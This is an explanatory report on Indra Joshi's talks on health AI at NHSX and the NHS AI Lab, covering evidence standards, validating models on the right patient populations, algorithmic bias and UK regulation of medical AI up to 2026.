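# Indra Joshi's talks and interviews on trust, bias and safe adoption of health AI

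## Who Indra Joshi is and what record her talks have left

Indra Joshi is a British doctor who led work on artificial intelligence for the National Health Service (NHS), the UK's public health system, until March 2022. From about 2018 she argued in talks, podcasts and interviews that the NHS could gain a great deal from AI and should adopt it carefully. She said that a product should come with evidence in proportion to what it does and be tested on the kind of patients it is meant for, that its makers should look for bias, and that staff and patients had to have confidence in it. She made these arguments while holding posts that let her act on them by writing guidance and directing public money, so her talks also record how policy on medical AI developed in England.

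Joshi studied medicine at University College London and worked in emergency departments. In *Dr Indra Joshi*, a 2021 interview in the European Medical Journal, she recalled that a busy emergency department had taught her who the health system's different users are, which helped when she moved into policy. By 2018 she was at NHS England, which oversees the country's health service, as clinical lead for "Empower the Person", a portfolio of digital services for the public. She was also deputy chair of the Clinical Digital Council, a group of senior clinicians from NHS bodies and regulators who advised on technology. In *Raising the standard in digital health*, an NHS England blog post from around the start of 2018, she set out the council's three tasks. The last was to explore what machine learning would mean for policy and regulation, and it is the earliest record of her work on AI policy.

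In mid-2019 she moved to NHSX, a new government unit for health technology. Shortly before it launched on 1 July, she told the Health Foundation, a British health charity, "We're still figuring out titles and roles." In November she was still NHSX's head of digital health and AI. She probably became Director of AI that winter, since the European Medical Journal's interviewer placed the appointment shortly before the pandemic. As director, she ran the £250 million NHS AI Lab programme.

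Alongside these jobs, Joshi was a founding ambassador of One HealthTech, a network that campaigns to include people of all backgrounds and disciplines in health technology. EHFG's *Joshi, Indra*, a conference biography from her early months at NHSX, also lists her as the network's clinical director.

Lovell, in *Former NHSX director of AI Indra Joshi joins Palantir Technologies*, reported that Joshi left on 31 March 2022 and quoted her farewell LinkedIn post, in which she looked back on "five rewarding years at NHS England". ITPro's *Palantir's poaching of former NHSX AI chief branded “scandalous”* gives the same date for her departure. London Tech Week's speaker page for June 2022, *Indra Joshi*, still listed her as Director of AI at NHSX.

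### NHSX and the NHS AI Lab

NHSX was a joint unit of the government's Department of Health and Social Care and two national health service bodies, NHS England and NHS Improvement. It pooled their technology staff and led digital policy for the NHS until early 2022. The unit's main early report on AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (Joshi and Morley, 2019), listed NHSX's five missions: to lighten the load on staff, give people direct access to information and services, make clinical records safely available wherever needed, improve patient safety, and raise productivity. AI was one possible means to those ends rather than a mission in itself, and Joshi usually spoke of it that way.

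The government announced the AI Lab on 8 August 2019. NHSX (2019) said the Lab was needed because most AI in health was "at best, proofs of concept" that worked in small, tightly controlled settings, and very few examples had reached large numbers of patients. The Lab's job was therefore mainly to get existing ideas into use. Companies that wanted to work with the NHS through the Lab would have to comply with the Code of Conduct, the government's ten principles for data-driven health technology. NHSX also planned to have a network of clinicians, patient groups, regulators, academics and data ethicists oversee the work.

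By May 2021 the Lab had five programmes, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Introducing AI across the NHS*, a report on one of Joshi's talks. More than half the money, £140 million, went to the AI in Health and Care Award (the AI Award), which funded companies to develop their products and test them in the NHS.

The AI Skunkworks was much smaller. "Skunkworks" is engineers' slang for a small team that works outside the usual procedures, and this one took on a single well-defined problem at a time. Joshi explained how it chose problems in *Accelerating the safe adoption of AI in health and care*, a set of slides from about November 2020. The data had to exist already and someone had to be legally in charge of it, the project had to be at an early stage, and the team that brought the problem had to commit to seeing it through. In one round, which the Lab modelled on the television programme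 *Dragons' Den*, staff from NHSX, the Department and the NHS pitched five ideas. The winner became Data Lens, a tool for searching descriptions of the data held in separate databases.

The regulation programme paid for four projects at the regulators: a joint advice service for developers, a faster process for reviewing applications, an extension of the Yellow Card scheme (through which people report side effects of medicines) to cover incidents with technology, and artificial ("synthetic") datasets on which a regulator can check an algorithm. The imaging programme began with the pandemic. It built the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database, a collection of X-rays and CT and MRI scans from hospitals across the country, and the Lab then looked into a permanent national platform for medical images. The Lab did its work on bias through the AI Ethics Initiative.

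The list of five changed over time. Joshi listed six programmes on her slides from about November 2020, and ethics was not one of them, although the description of the regulation programme included "ethically robust". In its place were two medical research programmes, one on genetic tests that could help screening services find the people most at risk and the other on diseases that tend to occur together.

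### Who decides whether the NHS uses a product

The Lab could pay for a product's trials, but it did not decide whether the product could legally be sold or control the budgets of the local NHS bodies that might buy it. For example, software that marks possible tumours on chest scans counts as a medical device because doctors use it in diagnosis, so the MHRA, the regulator of medicines and medical devices, regulates it. At the time of Joshi's early talks, such software needed a CE mark, which shows that a device meets the legal requirements for safety and performance.

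The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses whether treatments and technologies are effective and good value for the NHS. In December 2018 it published the Evidence Standards Framework, guidance on what evidence a digital health product should have, depending on what it does.

Much of what Joshi said about evidence was meant for commissioners, the NHS bodies and officials who choose which services and products to buy. In *Evidence Standards and AI*, her slides for an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) workshop, Joshi (2019) wrote that commissioners' key question was whether the digital tools they were buying were effective. A CE mark does not settle that question, because a tool can meet the legal requirements and still save a particular hospital neither time nor money.

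Developers also had to deal with the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and other providers, and the Health Research Authority, which oversees research on patients. Both belonged to the Lab's joint advice service, along with NICE and the MHRA. In *Regulating AI in health and care*, Matthew Gould, chief executive of NHSX, explained why he had called the regulators to a round-table on AI. Joshi sympathised with developers who got lost among the regulators. In a talk at the King's Fund, a health think tank, in March 2019, she said there were "bodies that you've never even heard of" (transcript in Joshi 2019, *What does the digital experience look like for patients at the moment?*).

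### The surviving record

That transcript is one of only four texts that preserve Joshi's spoken or interview answers at any length. It jumps between topics, as edited highlights do. The Health Foundation and European Medical Journal interviews are tidier, and one of the answers in the journal contains a reference note, which suggests that Joshi or her office supplied them in writing. The journal printed the interview in February 2021, but its questions about the pandemic "this year" and its November 2020 reference date place the exchange in late 2020. The least guarded text is *AI-Powered Healthcare*, the transcript of an episode of the podcast Clinical Grade, where she talks about disliking form-filling as a junior doctor and about the bad old days of paper street maps. Kra-Oz's episode list for the podcast, *Clinical Grade*, dates it to 26 April 2021.

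Slides are harder to use. Both surviving sets contain many facts about programmes but little reasoning. Under the heading "The hard stuff", the ITU slides have the line "Model management VS live audit", but we would need Joshi's spoken remarks to know what she thought about that choice. Press reports do include her remarks, but only those a journalist chose to keep. Healthcare in Europe quoted her directly and often. The British Medical Association's *Gender inequality* (2019) covers her remarks on biased algorithms in a few sentences, mostly in paraphrase. *Are the bots taking over?* (Joshi and Patel, 2018) describes a debate on AI that Joshi joined in virtual reality, before more than 120 avatars, but it covers the medium more than the arguments.

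For the other occasions, the written record is a title, a listing or a short description. In the abstract of *Creating a Trusted Narrative for Data Driven Technology*, a talk at the software conference QCon London, Joshi asked how the NHS could be sure that what it commissioned had been ethically developed, and how to bring the workforce along amid the hype, but the abstract doesn't include her answers. It is undated, though a file name on QCon London's *Speaker* page suggests early 2019. A Meetup listing for London's clinical data science group gives her half an hour on an evening about ethics and bias, with no title for her talk. The listing is also undated, but it advertises a paper by the other two speakers from a March 2019 journal issue.

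MobiHealthNews' *Quality of data matters to build AI to scale* (2020) gives a one-line summary of a video interview by HIMSS, a health technology association. Metacast's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in healthcare, with NHSX's Dr Indra Joshi* (2020) describes a 39-minute podcast about her background and the NHS AI Lab's projects. According to Feebris' *The NHS AI Lab, with Indra Joshi*, an episode of the podcast Ethical Data dealt with "shifting the narrative on what to celebrate" in AI, but the description doesn't specify what she wanted people to celebrate. After she left NHSX, João Bocas interviewed her on the value of AI in clinical settings (*João Bocas*). These descriptions are good evidence of which subjects she discussed, but they don't include her conclusions.

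| Date | Occasion | What survives in writing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Virtual-reality debate on AI in healthcare | Account by Joshi and Patel |
| January 2019 | ITU workshop | Joshi's full slides |
| Early 2019 | QCon London | Joshi's title and abstract |
| March 2019 | King's Fund event | Transcript of Joshi's talk |
| Probably 2019 | London clinical data science meetup | Meetup listing |
| May–June 2019 | Health Foundation interview | Full text from the Health Foundation |
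| About 1 November 2019 | BMA and Medical Women's Federation conference | Brief report by the BMA |
| 4 September 2020 | HIMSS video | One-line summary by MobiHealthNews |
| About November 2020 | Presentation on the Royal College of Anaesthetists' website | Joshi's full slides |
| 29 November 2020 | HealthTech Podcast | Description on Metacast |
| February 2021 | European Medical Journal interview | Full text in the European Medical Journal |
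| 26 April 2021 | Clinical Grade podcast | Full transcript, *AI-Powered Healthcare* |
| May 2021 | Intelligent Health conference | Report with quotations by Healthcare in Europe |
| 25 June 2021 | Ethical Data podcast | Description and date from Feebris |
| After March 2022 | Interview with João Bocas | Title and one line from Bocas |

Joshi spoke at nearly all of these as an official, and it is hard to tell her own opinions from her department's. The phrase "safe, ethical and effective", for example, looks like a departmental line but may well have been partly hers. It was in the title of her 2021 Intelligent Health talk, and Brhmie Balaram, the Lab's head of AI research and ethics, used the same words when asked about the Lab's aims in *5 Q's for Brhmie Balaram* (Mueller, 2021). But Joshi had already used it with the Health Foundation in 2019, before the government announced the Lab, and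 NHSX credited its AI team with developing the Code of Conduct. She rarely marked a view as personal, though on Clinical Grade she said "on a personal level" that she hoped technology would narrow health inequalities.

Her hosts were not neutral either. Healthy.io, the company behind Clinical Grade, sells home testing kits, and Joshi's own slides list it as one of ten winners of AI Award funding for the most advanced products. Its chief commercial officer, Katherine Ward, asked most of the questions. The host of Ethical Data, Elina Naydenova, runs Feebris, a remote monitoring company. The HealthTech Podcast's description also announced that the Award was open for applications. In the three interviews that survive in full, the interviewers ask about obstacles in general, but none asks about a product that failed.

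Joshi's signed writing fills some of the gaps in the record of her talks. *Evidence for Effectiveness in Digital Health Innovations* (Joshi, 2018) and her article *Knowing what good looks like* explained the evidence standards at more length than any slide, and *Ensuring the UK is a destination of choice for AI development* (Joshi, 2020) did something similar for the Lab. Such articles can confirm a position she only sketched in a talk, but not that she presented it to a particular audience. The 2019 NHSX report needs more care because Joshi and her colleague Jess Morley edited it and ministers wrote the foreword, so a sentence in it may be someone else's.

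## Her case for evidence and validation before NHS use

In January 2019, a month after NICE published the Evidence Standards Framework, Joshi presented it at the ITU workshop as a way to help commissioners choose from the NHS's library of health apps. According to her slides, commissioners would be able to look up the evidence developers had submitted.

### How the framework sorts products

Health systems usually judge a treatment by published studies. These take time and money, and apps change quickly, so by 2018 many digital products had reached the market with little evidence behind them. *The NICE Evidence Standards Framework for digital health and care technologies* (Unsworth, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the background to NHS England's decision to commission new standards from NICE. Joshi was one of the paper's fifteen authors. The team looked for a scheme it could borrow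 and found eight that came close, but none defined the evidence a product must have. The team then wrote its own and worked through drafts in 13 workshops with more than 150 people.

Under the framework, the evidence a product needs depends on what it does and how much harm it could cause. A ward management system, which is unlikely to have a measurable effect on any one patient, is in the lowest tier and needs no published evidence. Software that diagnoses disease is in the highest tier and needs published comparative studies. A product with several functions goes into the tier of its riskiest function. The team had considered using CE mark classes instead, but those concern safety rather than effectiveness, and many health apps fall outside them. In her launch post, Joshi wrote that sorting products by function helped keep the evidence "both relevant and proportionate".

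Her example on the slides was a simple health tracker, such as Active 10 or Chill Panda. It belonged in tier 2, "simple monitoring" (NICE later replaced the tier numbers with letters). The user records health information, which stays on the device. An app that sent the same readings to a doctor would not qualify for tier 2, presumably because the doctor might act on a wrong reading. The slide also had a prompt to ask whether the users would include children or adults at risk.

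Another slide compared minimum standards with best practice. To meet the minimum standard for credibility, a developer had to show that UK health or care professionals had helped to design, develop or test the product, or had signed it off. Best practice was to publish the evidence of their role. To meet the minimum standard for relevance to NHS care, the developer needed a successful UK pilot and proof that the product could cope with the expected number of users, for example by having enough server capacity. Best practice was successful use in the health and care system itself.

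A developer could meet both minimum standards without measuring whether anyone's health had improved. The credibility standard matches the one Unsworth and colleagues give for the lowest tier, so the slide probably shows the minimum for every product, with further requirements for riskier ones.

### The Code of Conduct and "the hard stuff"

The framework gave the detail of one of the ten principles in the Code of Conduct, which was to generate evidence of effectiveness and value for money. Joshi numbered this principle 8 on her slides and 9 in her launch post. The other principles covered what a developer should do before and alongside gathering that evidence, such as understanding the users, taking only the data needed, being open about the limits of the data and the algorithm, and building in security.

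Joshi listed the laws and guidance that applied to each principle. For the principles on data, she could list two data protection laws and several codes of practice. Under Principle 7, developers should show what type of algorithm they were using, how it used data, how they had validated its performance and how it would fit into existing systems. For this principle, she could list only one law, the General Data Protection Regulation, and some work in progress, including a "sandbox" of synthetic data where developers could try out algorithms.

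Principle 7 appeared again on the slide headed "The hard stuff", with the question "What does this mean and how can we demonstrate?" The slide also included the question of what the evidence standards for applied AI should be, which Joshi's team was working on with an international group led from Imperial College London. It also listed regulatory changes, including the choice between managing models and auditing them live.

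These were hard partly because NICE had left out the most difficult products. Unsworth and colleagues explained that the framework covered "fixed" algorithms, which stay the same while a commissioner is paying for them or change only in periodic releases, but not adaptive ones, which keep changing as they take in new data. A trial done before purchase still applies to a fixed algorithm a year later, but it may not apply to an adaptive one, so someone has to either control each change to the model or keep checking its results in use. That is probably what Joshi meant by model management and live audit.

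### Why evidence from a small trial may not hold

By the time of the Clinical Grade podcast in April 2021, Joshi had run the AI Lab for more than a year, and her argument had moved from what evidence a developer should have to where it came from. In *AI-Powered Healthcare* she said that a company can sometimes get good evidence in a small population but then struggle to show that its product will stay safe and cost-effective in a larger one. She said a separate problem with AI was getting developers to validate their models on the population that the product "is supposed to work on".

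She gave no numbers, but a made-up example shows why the population matters. Suppose a model flags 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). A company tests it on 1,000 patients at a specialist clinic, 10% of whom have the disease. The NHS then uses it to screen 1,000 members of the public, 1% of whom have it.

| | Clinic (10% have the disease) | Public (1% have the disease) |
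|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correct positive results | 90 | 9 |
| People without the disease | 900 | 990 |
| False positive results | 90 | 99 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 90 of 180 (50%) | 9 of 108 (about 8%) |

In general, if *p* is the share of people who have the disease, the share of positive results that are correct is

sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

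By the usual measures, the model is equally accurate at the clinic and among the public. But doctors follow up two people for every case they find at the clinic, and twelve among the public. A tool that was good value in the trial could easily be poor value in a screening programme, where the ten extra people followed up for each case would have the worry and perhaps a biopsy.

The NHS could calculate all of that in advance if it knew how common the disease was, but it could not predict whether the sensitivity and specificity would themselves change, for example because of different scanners, milder cases or a different ethnic mix. The only way to find out is to test the model on the patients it would be used for, and I think this is the stronger reason for Joshi's rule.

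Joshi also said that randomised trials and other traditional methods had "got to be seen slightly differently" for algorithms, though she did not explain what should change. She thought good evidence was not enough. A product also had to fit into how hospitals treat patients and how commissioners spend money, and then stay there, which she called "a real challenge".

### What the Lab paid for

Joshi's main answer to the need for evidence was the AI Award. In December 2020 she wrote that its first round was supporting 42 projects, from early research to first tests with patients. The Lab was also trying out a few further developed products across several hospitals and GP practices, to gather the evidence for a national rollout. These products included Healthy.io's home kidney test, Aidence's software for finding early lung cancer and Ultromics' software for reading heart scans.

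These mature products could already be sold legally, but Emma Hughes, who led the Award's evaluations, explained in NICE's *Accelerated Access Collaborative* that they still had too little evidence to justify large-scale NHS use. NICE compared each company's evidence with the Evidence Standards Framework and listed the gaps, which independent evaluators then set out to fill. For a skin cancer tool, the evaluators had planned to weigh costs against benefits in pounds, but they changed the analysis because the framework called for benefits to be measured by how long and how well patients live.

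Joshi linked other policies to the same argument. Developers could build and test their models on the scans in the COVID-19 chest imaging database. She told the European Medical Journal that the Lab was also considering "representative data platforms to help validate models". Local NHS bodies would buy many of the products, so the Lab wrote them a buyer's guide. The regulators' joint advice service was meant to give developers a clearer path from an idea to large-scale use.

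In the same interview she complained that "the rate of innovation is outpacing regulation and policy". She was worried about a bottleneck that delays useful tools in reaching patients, whereas people who say this are often warning that unsafe products will slip through.

### Whether proportionate standards are strict enough

NHSX's survey of AI developers from May and June 2019, described in the report that Joshi and Morley edited, also gives some reason to worry about safety. About half of the developers had not sought ethical approval at the start of development. Almost a third were not following the Code of Conduct or were unsure whether they were, mostly because they had not heard of it. Half did not intend to seek a CE mark, most often because they thought the medical device rules did not apply to them.

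Some of them were surely right, since a tool that only plans staff rotas is not a medical device. But NHSX suspected a general misunderstanding, because it was often unclear whether an algorithm counted as a device. This uncertainty is a problem for proportionate standards, which only work if people put products in the correct tier.

NHS England's *Planning and implementing real-world AI evaluations* reports that some evaluators, companies and NICE staff also disagreed about which tier to assign to algorithms meant to make clinical administration more efficient. They disagreed because they had different views of how much harm such an algorithm could do if it went wrong.

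NICE dealt with part of the problem in August 2022, four months after Joshi left, when it updated its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) to cover algorithms that retrain over time. The updated framework also splits the top tier into four groups, according to whether the product's information informs later care, helps to guide it, leads promptly to a diagnosis, or leads promptly to treatment. A system that sorts patients by their symptoms now belongs in the top tier, while one that manages non-clinical staffing stays in the lowest. NICE also added standards for products that the NHS uses while evidence is still coming in. The framework is not mandatory for commissioners.

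The original standards were reasonable for a health tracker but incomplete for AI. Joshi's "hard stuff" slide suggests that she knew this in 2019, but NICE took more than three years to add the standards for algorithms that change.

### What the Award's evaluations found

NHS England commissioned independent evaluations of 13 mature products. Some evaluators got different accuracy results from those the developer had reported, which is the best evidence for Joshi's view that a developer's own figures are not enough. Radiologists using one product found it had trouble detecting lung nodules next to a blood vessel.

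It was harder to show that the products improved care. The evaluators planned only two of the 13 studies as randomised trials. Most of the others compared hospitals before and after they started using the product, and some of these also used a similar hospital without the product as a control. NHS England defended this choice, saying that some hospitals already had the software and companies wanted to update it during the study. But with a before-and-after comparison, it is easy to credit the AI with the effect of something else that changed at the same time. One stroke product, for example, analysed brain scans and also let doctors view them remotely, and the evaluators had to use interviews to separate the two effects. Joshi had praised Brainomix's stroke software for combining the same two features.

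Some of the trouble came from the way the Award worked. NHS England brought in the evaluators after it had chosen the projects and the companies had settled their deployment plans. This sometimes limited the choice of hospitals or ruled out randomisation. The evaluations were also slow. When reviewers looked at the 13 evaluations between October 2022 and March 2023, about two years after the first awards, only four had interim results. NHS England concluded that a study across several sites needs at least two years. Better coordination between regulators, which Joshi wanted, would not shorten that by much.

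### What became of the Lab

The Lab never received its full £250 million. Digital Health News' *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* (2024) put the reduced budget at £139 million, of which £113 million went to 83 Award projects. On those figures, the Award lost about a fifth of its planned £140 million, while the rest of the Lab's work had £26 million instead of £110 million. *Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England*, a comparison of three national NHS technology programmes, gives a slightly higher total of £143.5 million.

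University of Edinburgh researchers evaluated the whole programme in 2024, using 1,021 documents and 85 interviews. They found that the Lab had made important contributions to national policy and regulation, and that some of its technologies had improved care and given a high return on investment. But according to *A mixed methods formative evaluation of the United Kingdom National Health Service*, changing objectives, limited capacity and a poor match with what services needed had held back wider use. Joshi described a similar difficulty on Clinical Grade, and it remained despite £113 million of awards.

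### Regulation and rollout in 2025 and 2026

Medical device law already contains a version of Joshi's rule about validation. In MHRA's 2025 response, *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the government said that manufacturers must document evidence for their product's intended use, and that this covers the risk of a model failing to work on new patients. It promised more detailed guidance.

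Many people in the field wanted more than that. The MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 and called for evidence that winter. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reported that 73% of the 761 respondents disagreed that the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so the figure is a poor guide to opinion across the NHS.

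The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It recommended that the NHS use a new model under close supervision and that the MHRA authorise it more fully once it had performed well. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to a learner driver's L-plates. The commission also wanted stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA and continuous monitoring of AI devices throughout their working lives, which resembles the "live audit" on Joshi's slide.

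On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, but most of the work remains to be done. Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) lists draft guidance on changes to AI devices, due by December 2026, and a full timetable, due by spring 2027. The MHRA will also consult in 2027 on how to decide whether an AI product is a medical device and what class it belongs to, a question that confused developers in NHSX's survey eight years earlier.

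The NHS is expanding its use of AI before the new rules are in place. In July 2026 it announced how it would spend £10 billion on technology over three years, including a national rollout of AI notetaking, which records appointments and drafts the clinical summary. The main evidence in NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* is a study led by Great Ormond Street Hospital, in which clinicians could spend nearly a quarter more of their time with patients. Researchers are still preparing some of the evidence on cost and productivity. *Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technology in the National Health Service in England* is a plan for a study across several sites in mental health, outpatient and emergency care.

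The other main product is an AI tool in the NHS App that directs patients to a GP, a pharmacy or A&E. The evidence for it is much closer to the situation Joshi warned about. NHS England plans to offer the tool to every app user by April 2028. The initial trial took place at a single rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients. The number of people queuing on the phone there fell by 29%, and patients remained as satisfied as before. The announcement includes no figure for how often the tool sent someone to the wrong service.

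## Her account of bias in health AI and how to reduce it

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how well or how fairly a model works for different groups. A model can pass a test on the right patients and still work badly for some of them. In a signed article for the website Business and Industry, Joshi named programmers' unintended preferences, racial bias in data sets, and "funding disparities for some health issues over others" as sources of algorithmic bias. She probably wrote the undated article between late 2020 and the autumn of 2021, because she mentions products that the AI Award was already funding and describes research with the Health Foundation as "launching soon". The Lab announced those research projects in October 2021.

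### How each source leads to unequal care

Joshi gave each source only a few words, but other researchers have explained how they work.

Programmers' preferences affect a product from the start. A developer may choose a disease out of personal interest, as Laws and Cockburn point out in *Data Fit for Health Equity* (2025). The choice of what the model should predict can do more damage. In *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) give the example of an American algorithm that helped to decide who got extra care. It used the past cost of each patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. The health system had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Developers can make such a choice without being prejudiced, which fits Joshi's word "unintentional".

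Bias gets into data in several ways. If a data set includes few people from a group, a model has little to learn from about that group. Alderman and colleagues mention a model for detecting sudden kidney damage that worked less well for women because its training data was imbalanced by sex. Records can also lack the details needed to reveal bias. O'Brien, Van Dael and colleagues, in *Addressing Racial and Ethnic Inequity in Data-driven Health Technologies*, report anecdotal evidence that before the pandemic only 60–70% of GP records included the patient's ethnicity. Deleting ethnicity from the data doesn't solve the problem, since a model can infer race from other information without being trained to.

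Research funding affects who benefits from health AI before any product exists. If a disease mainly affects one minority and attracts little research money, there will be less data on it, fewer developers will work on it, and its patients may get no AI tool at all. Testing products for bias would not reveal this gap, because there would be no product for that disease to test.

O'Brien and colleagues also list funding disparities and biased data, but Joshi was one of their interviewees, so their list doesn't independently support hers. They add that health services can use a tool unfairly after it is built, a cause she left out.

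### Representative data and misleading averages

Joshi's main remedy was better data. She told the European Medical Journal that developers need to train AI on large amounts of data "that represent the whole population". Many developers can't get such data, which was one reason the Lab was considering national platforms for validating models. A single hospital often had too few people from small population groups to test a model on them, but a national platform could include enough.

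As an invented example, suppose a company tests a cancer model on 1,000 patients who have the disease. The model finds 92% of cases (828) among 900 patients from one group, and 70% (70) among 100 patients from another. That makes 898 cases in total, so the company can truthfully advertise a sensitivity of about 90%. But the model misses 30% of cases in the smaller group, compared with 8% in the larger one. The overall figure is weighted by group size, so it would rise to about 91% if the company had tested 950 patients from the first group and only 50 from the second.

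The 2019 NHSX report that Joshi and Morley edited also raised the question of whether an algorithm recognised cancer equally well in the mammograms of people of different ethnicities. Most developers in NHSX's survey said they had assessed their data for bias. But according to the report's chapter on regulation, no regulator directly oversaw the quality of training data, so nobody was responsible for preventing bias.

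Data that mirror the population may still include too few people from a small group. According to the 2018 figures in O'Brien and colleagues' report, 3.4% of people in the UK belonged to Black ethnic groups. If a disease were equally common in all ethnic groups, a representative sample of 1,000 cases would include about 34 Black patients. If a model found 70% of those cases, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. Testing a model properly on such a group requires data in which the group makes up a larger share than it does in the population.

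### The workforce and wider access

Joshi's remedy for programmers' preferences was a more diverse workforce. In the European Medical Journal interview, she said that people need to see themselves represented in technology, including in senior leadership. She wanted employers to say clearly that they need a wide range of skills, and to challenge misconceptions about what working in AI involves. She gave no evidence that diverse teams build fairer models. They would plausibly notice more problems, but a diverse team could still have chosen cost as a stand-in for illness.

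She was also hopeful about what AI could do for people whom the health system serves badly. In *AI-Powered Healthcare* she suggested that technology running "in the background" could record symptoms or help with appointments that people might otherwise miss, and that developers could translate it into different languages. A tool that improves access can still give some people worse advice. In the University of Birmingham's *Biased health data is a mirror of society* (2025), the AI researcher Xiaoxuan Liu describes a digital health assistant that misdiagnosed women having heart attacks and sent them to a psychiatrist instead of an emergency department.

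### What the ethics programme paid for

The Lab pursued both aims through its AI Ethics Initiative. According to NHS England's *The AI Ethics Initiative*, a main focus was countering inequalities that come from how people design and use AI. Digital Health's *New £1.4m AI funding aims to reduce racial health inequalities* (2021) reports that the Lab and the Health Foundation ran a research competition on race and ethnicity, and that four projects shared £1.4 million in October 2021.

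Two of the projects used AI to tackle inequality directly. A University of Westminster team worked on a chatbot that advises on sexually transmitted infections, to encourage more people from minority ethnic groups to get tested. Researchers at Loughborough University used AI to look for the causes of harm to mothers from different ethnic groups.

The third project tested whether AI products for diabetic eye screening work equally well for everyone. The NHS photographs the eyes of people with diabetes, and up to three trained graders check the images for damage to the retina. AI could clear the low-risk images and leave the rest to the graders. For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 companies to take part, and eight did. The team ran those companies' products on images from about 200,000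 screening visits in north-east London, where 39% of patients were South Asian, 32% White and 17% Black.

Every product found at least 95% of cases of the most advanced disease. For severe disease, the differences between groups were usually under two percentage points, and Rudnicka and colleagues concluded that performance was equitable. The differences were larger for all disease that needs hospital referral, most of which is milder.

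| Product | White | Black | South Asian | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRISTi 2.0 | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.2% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 84.2% |
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 89.8% |
| Remidio | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 83.7% |

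*Share of referable disease that each product found, leaving out images too poor to grade. Source: Rudnicka and colleagues.*

Six of the eight products found a smaller share of cases in Black patients than in White patients. The NHS expects its human graders to find more than 85% of referable cases. DRISTi 2.0 meets that standard overall but not for Black patients, much like the model in the invented example. It also had a lower false alarm rate among Black patients (38%) than among White patients (54%), so it seems less likely to flag Black patients' images whether or not they have the disease. Lowering the threshold for Black patients might close the gap but would cause more false alarms.

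The fourth project, STANDING Together, wrote standards for health data sets. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, and Alderman and colleagues published the 29 recommendations in December 2024. Eighteen concern what people who build a data set should record, such as where the data came from, which groups they cover and how they might be biased. The other 11 are for data users, who should test their models on groups with worse health. Laws and Cockburn wrote in December 2025 that the MHRA and other bodies had acknowledged the recommendations, but that more work was needed to get people to adopt them and that following them in full could be expensive.

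The Ethics Initiative also supported research at the Oxford Internet Institute on ways to make AI more accountable. According to NHS England's summary, the research found that a common class of technical fixes for bias in image analysis made results more equal by making models less accurate, including for the most disadvantaged groups. In the invented example, a developer could equalize the results by making the model find 70% of cases in both groups, but it would then miss another 198 cancers.

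### The algorithmic impact assessment

In her article, Joshi also called for algorithmic impact assessments, in which developers work out, before anyone uses a system, whom it may affect and how it may harm them. The Lab asked the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, to design one. Their agreement, *MoU for algorithmic impact assessment project*, dates from March 2021, and the design followed in February 2022, a month before Joshi left.

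Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) sets out a process in seven steps for developers who want data from the proposed National Medical Imaging Platform:

1. The developers fill in a template on what their system is for, whom it will affect, what could go wrong and how they would reduce the harm.
2. The platform's data access committee decides which applications go forward.
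3. The developers discuss the possible benefits and harms at a workshop with patients and members of the public.
4. They add what they learned to the template.
5. The committee weighs the risks and the planned safeguards, and grants or refuses access to the data.
6. The completed assessment goes online.
7. The developers keep it up to date, for example after a major redesign of the model.

The assessment has force because the committee can refuse data, but a company that already has data from elsewhere could ignore it. The institute itself warned that such assessments were "largely untested" in the public sector and needed other checks alongside them, such as audits.

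The pilot's announcement was more ambitious, and Clinical Services Journal's *Trials to eradicate bias in healthcare AI* presented it as a world first. The Lab planned to use the assessment for both the existing chest imaging database and the new platform, according to Computer Weekly's *NHS England works with Ada Lovelace Institute to tackle AI bias*. Slides from the research company Ipsos (2022) give spring 2022 as the start of the trial.

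It is unclear what happened to the trial, but it probably lapsed when the programme ended. NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, a web page last edited in February 2026, has a notice that the programme is complete, but the text still describes the assessment as "being trialled". NHS England does not seem to have published results or announced that it adopted or dropped the assessment. University of Edinburgh's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* doesn't mention it either.

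### Whether a product can be free of bias

On Clinical Grade, Joshi said that a product should be "not biased in any way". No test can establish this, because researchers can compare only the groups that someone has recorded, and each combination of age, sex and ethnicity gives a smaller group and a less certain result. Rudnicka and colleagues calculated that it would take 200,000 screening visits to measure precisely how well the products found the most serious eye disease in just three ethnic groups.

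"Unbiased" also has several meanings, and a model usually can't satisfy all of them at once. If the clinic patients and the public in the previous section's example were two ethnic groups, the model would be equally accurate for sick people in both groups, and for healthy people in both groups, but a positive result would be much less reliable in the group where the disease was rarer. This difference would disappear only if the disease were equally common in both groups or the model gave no false positives.

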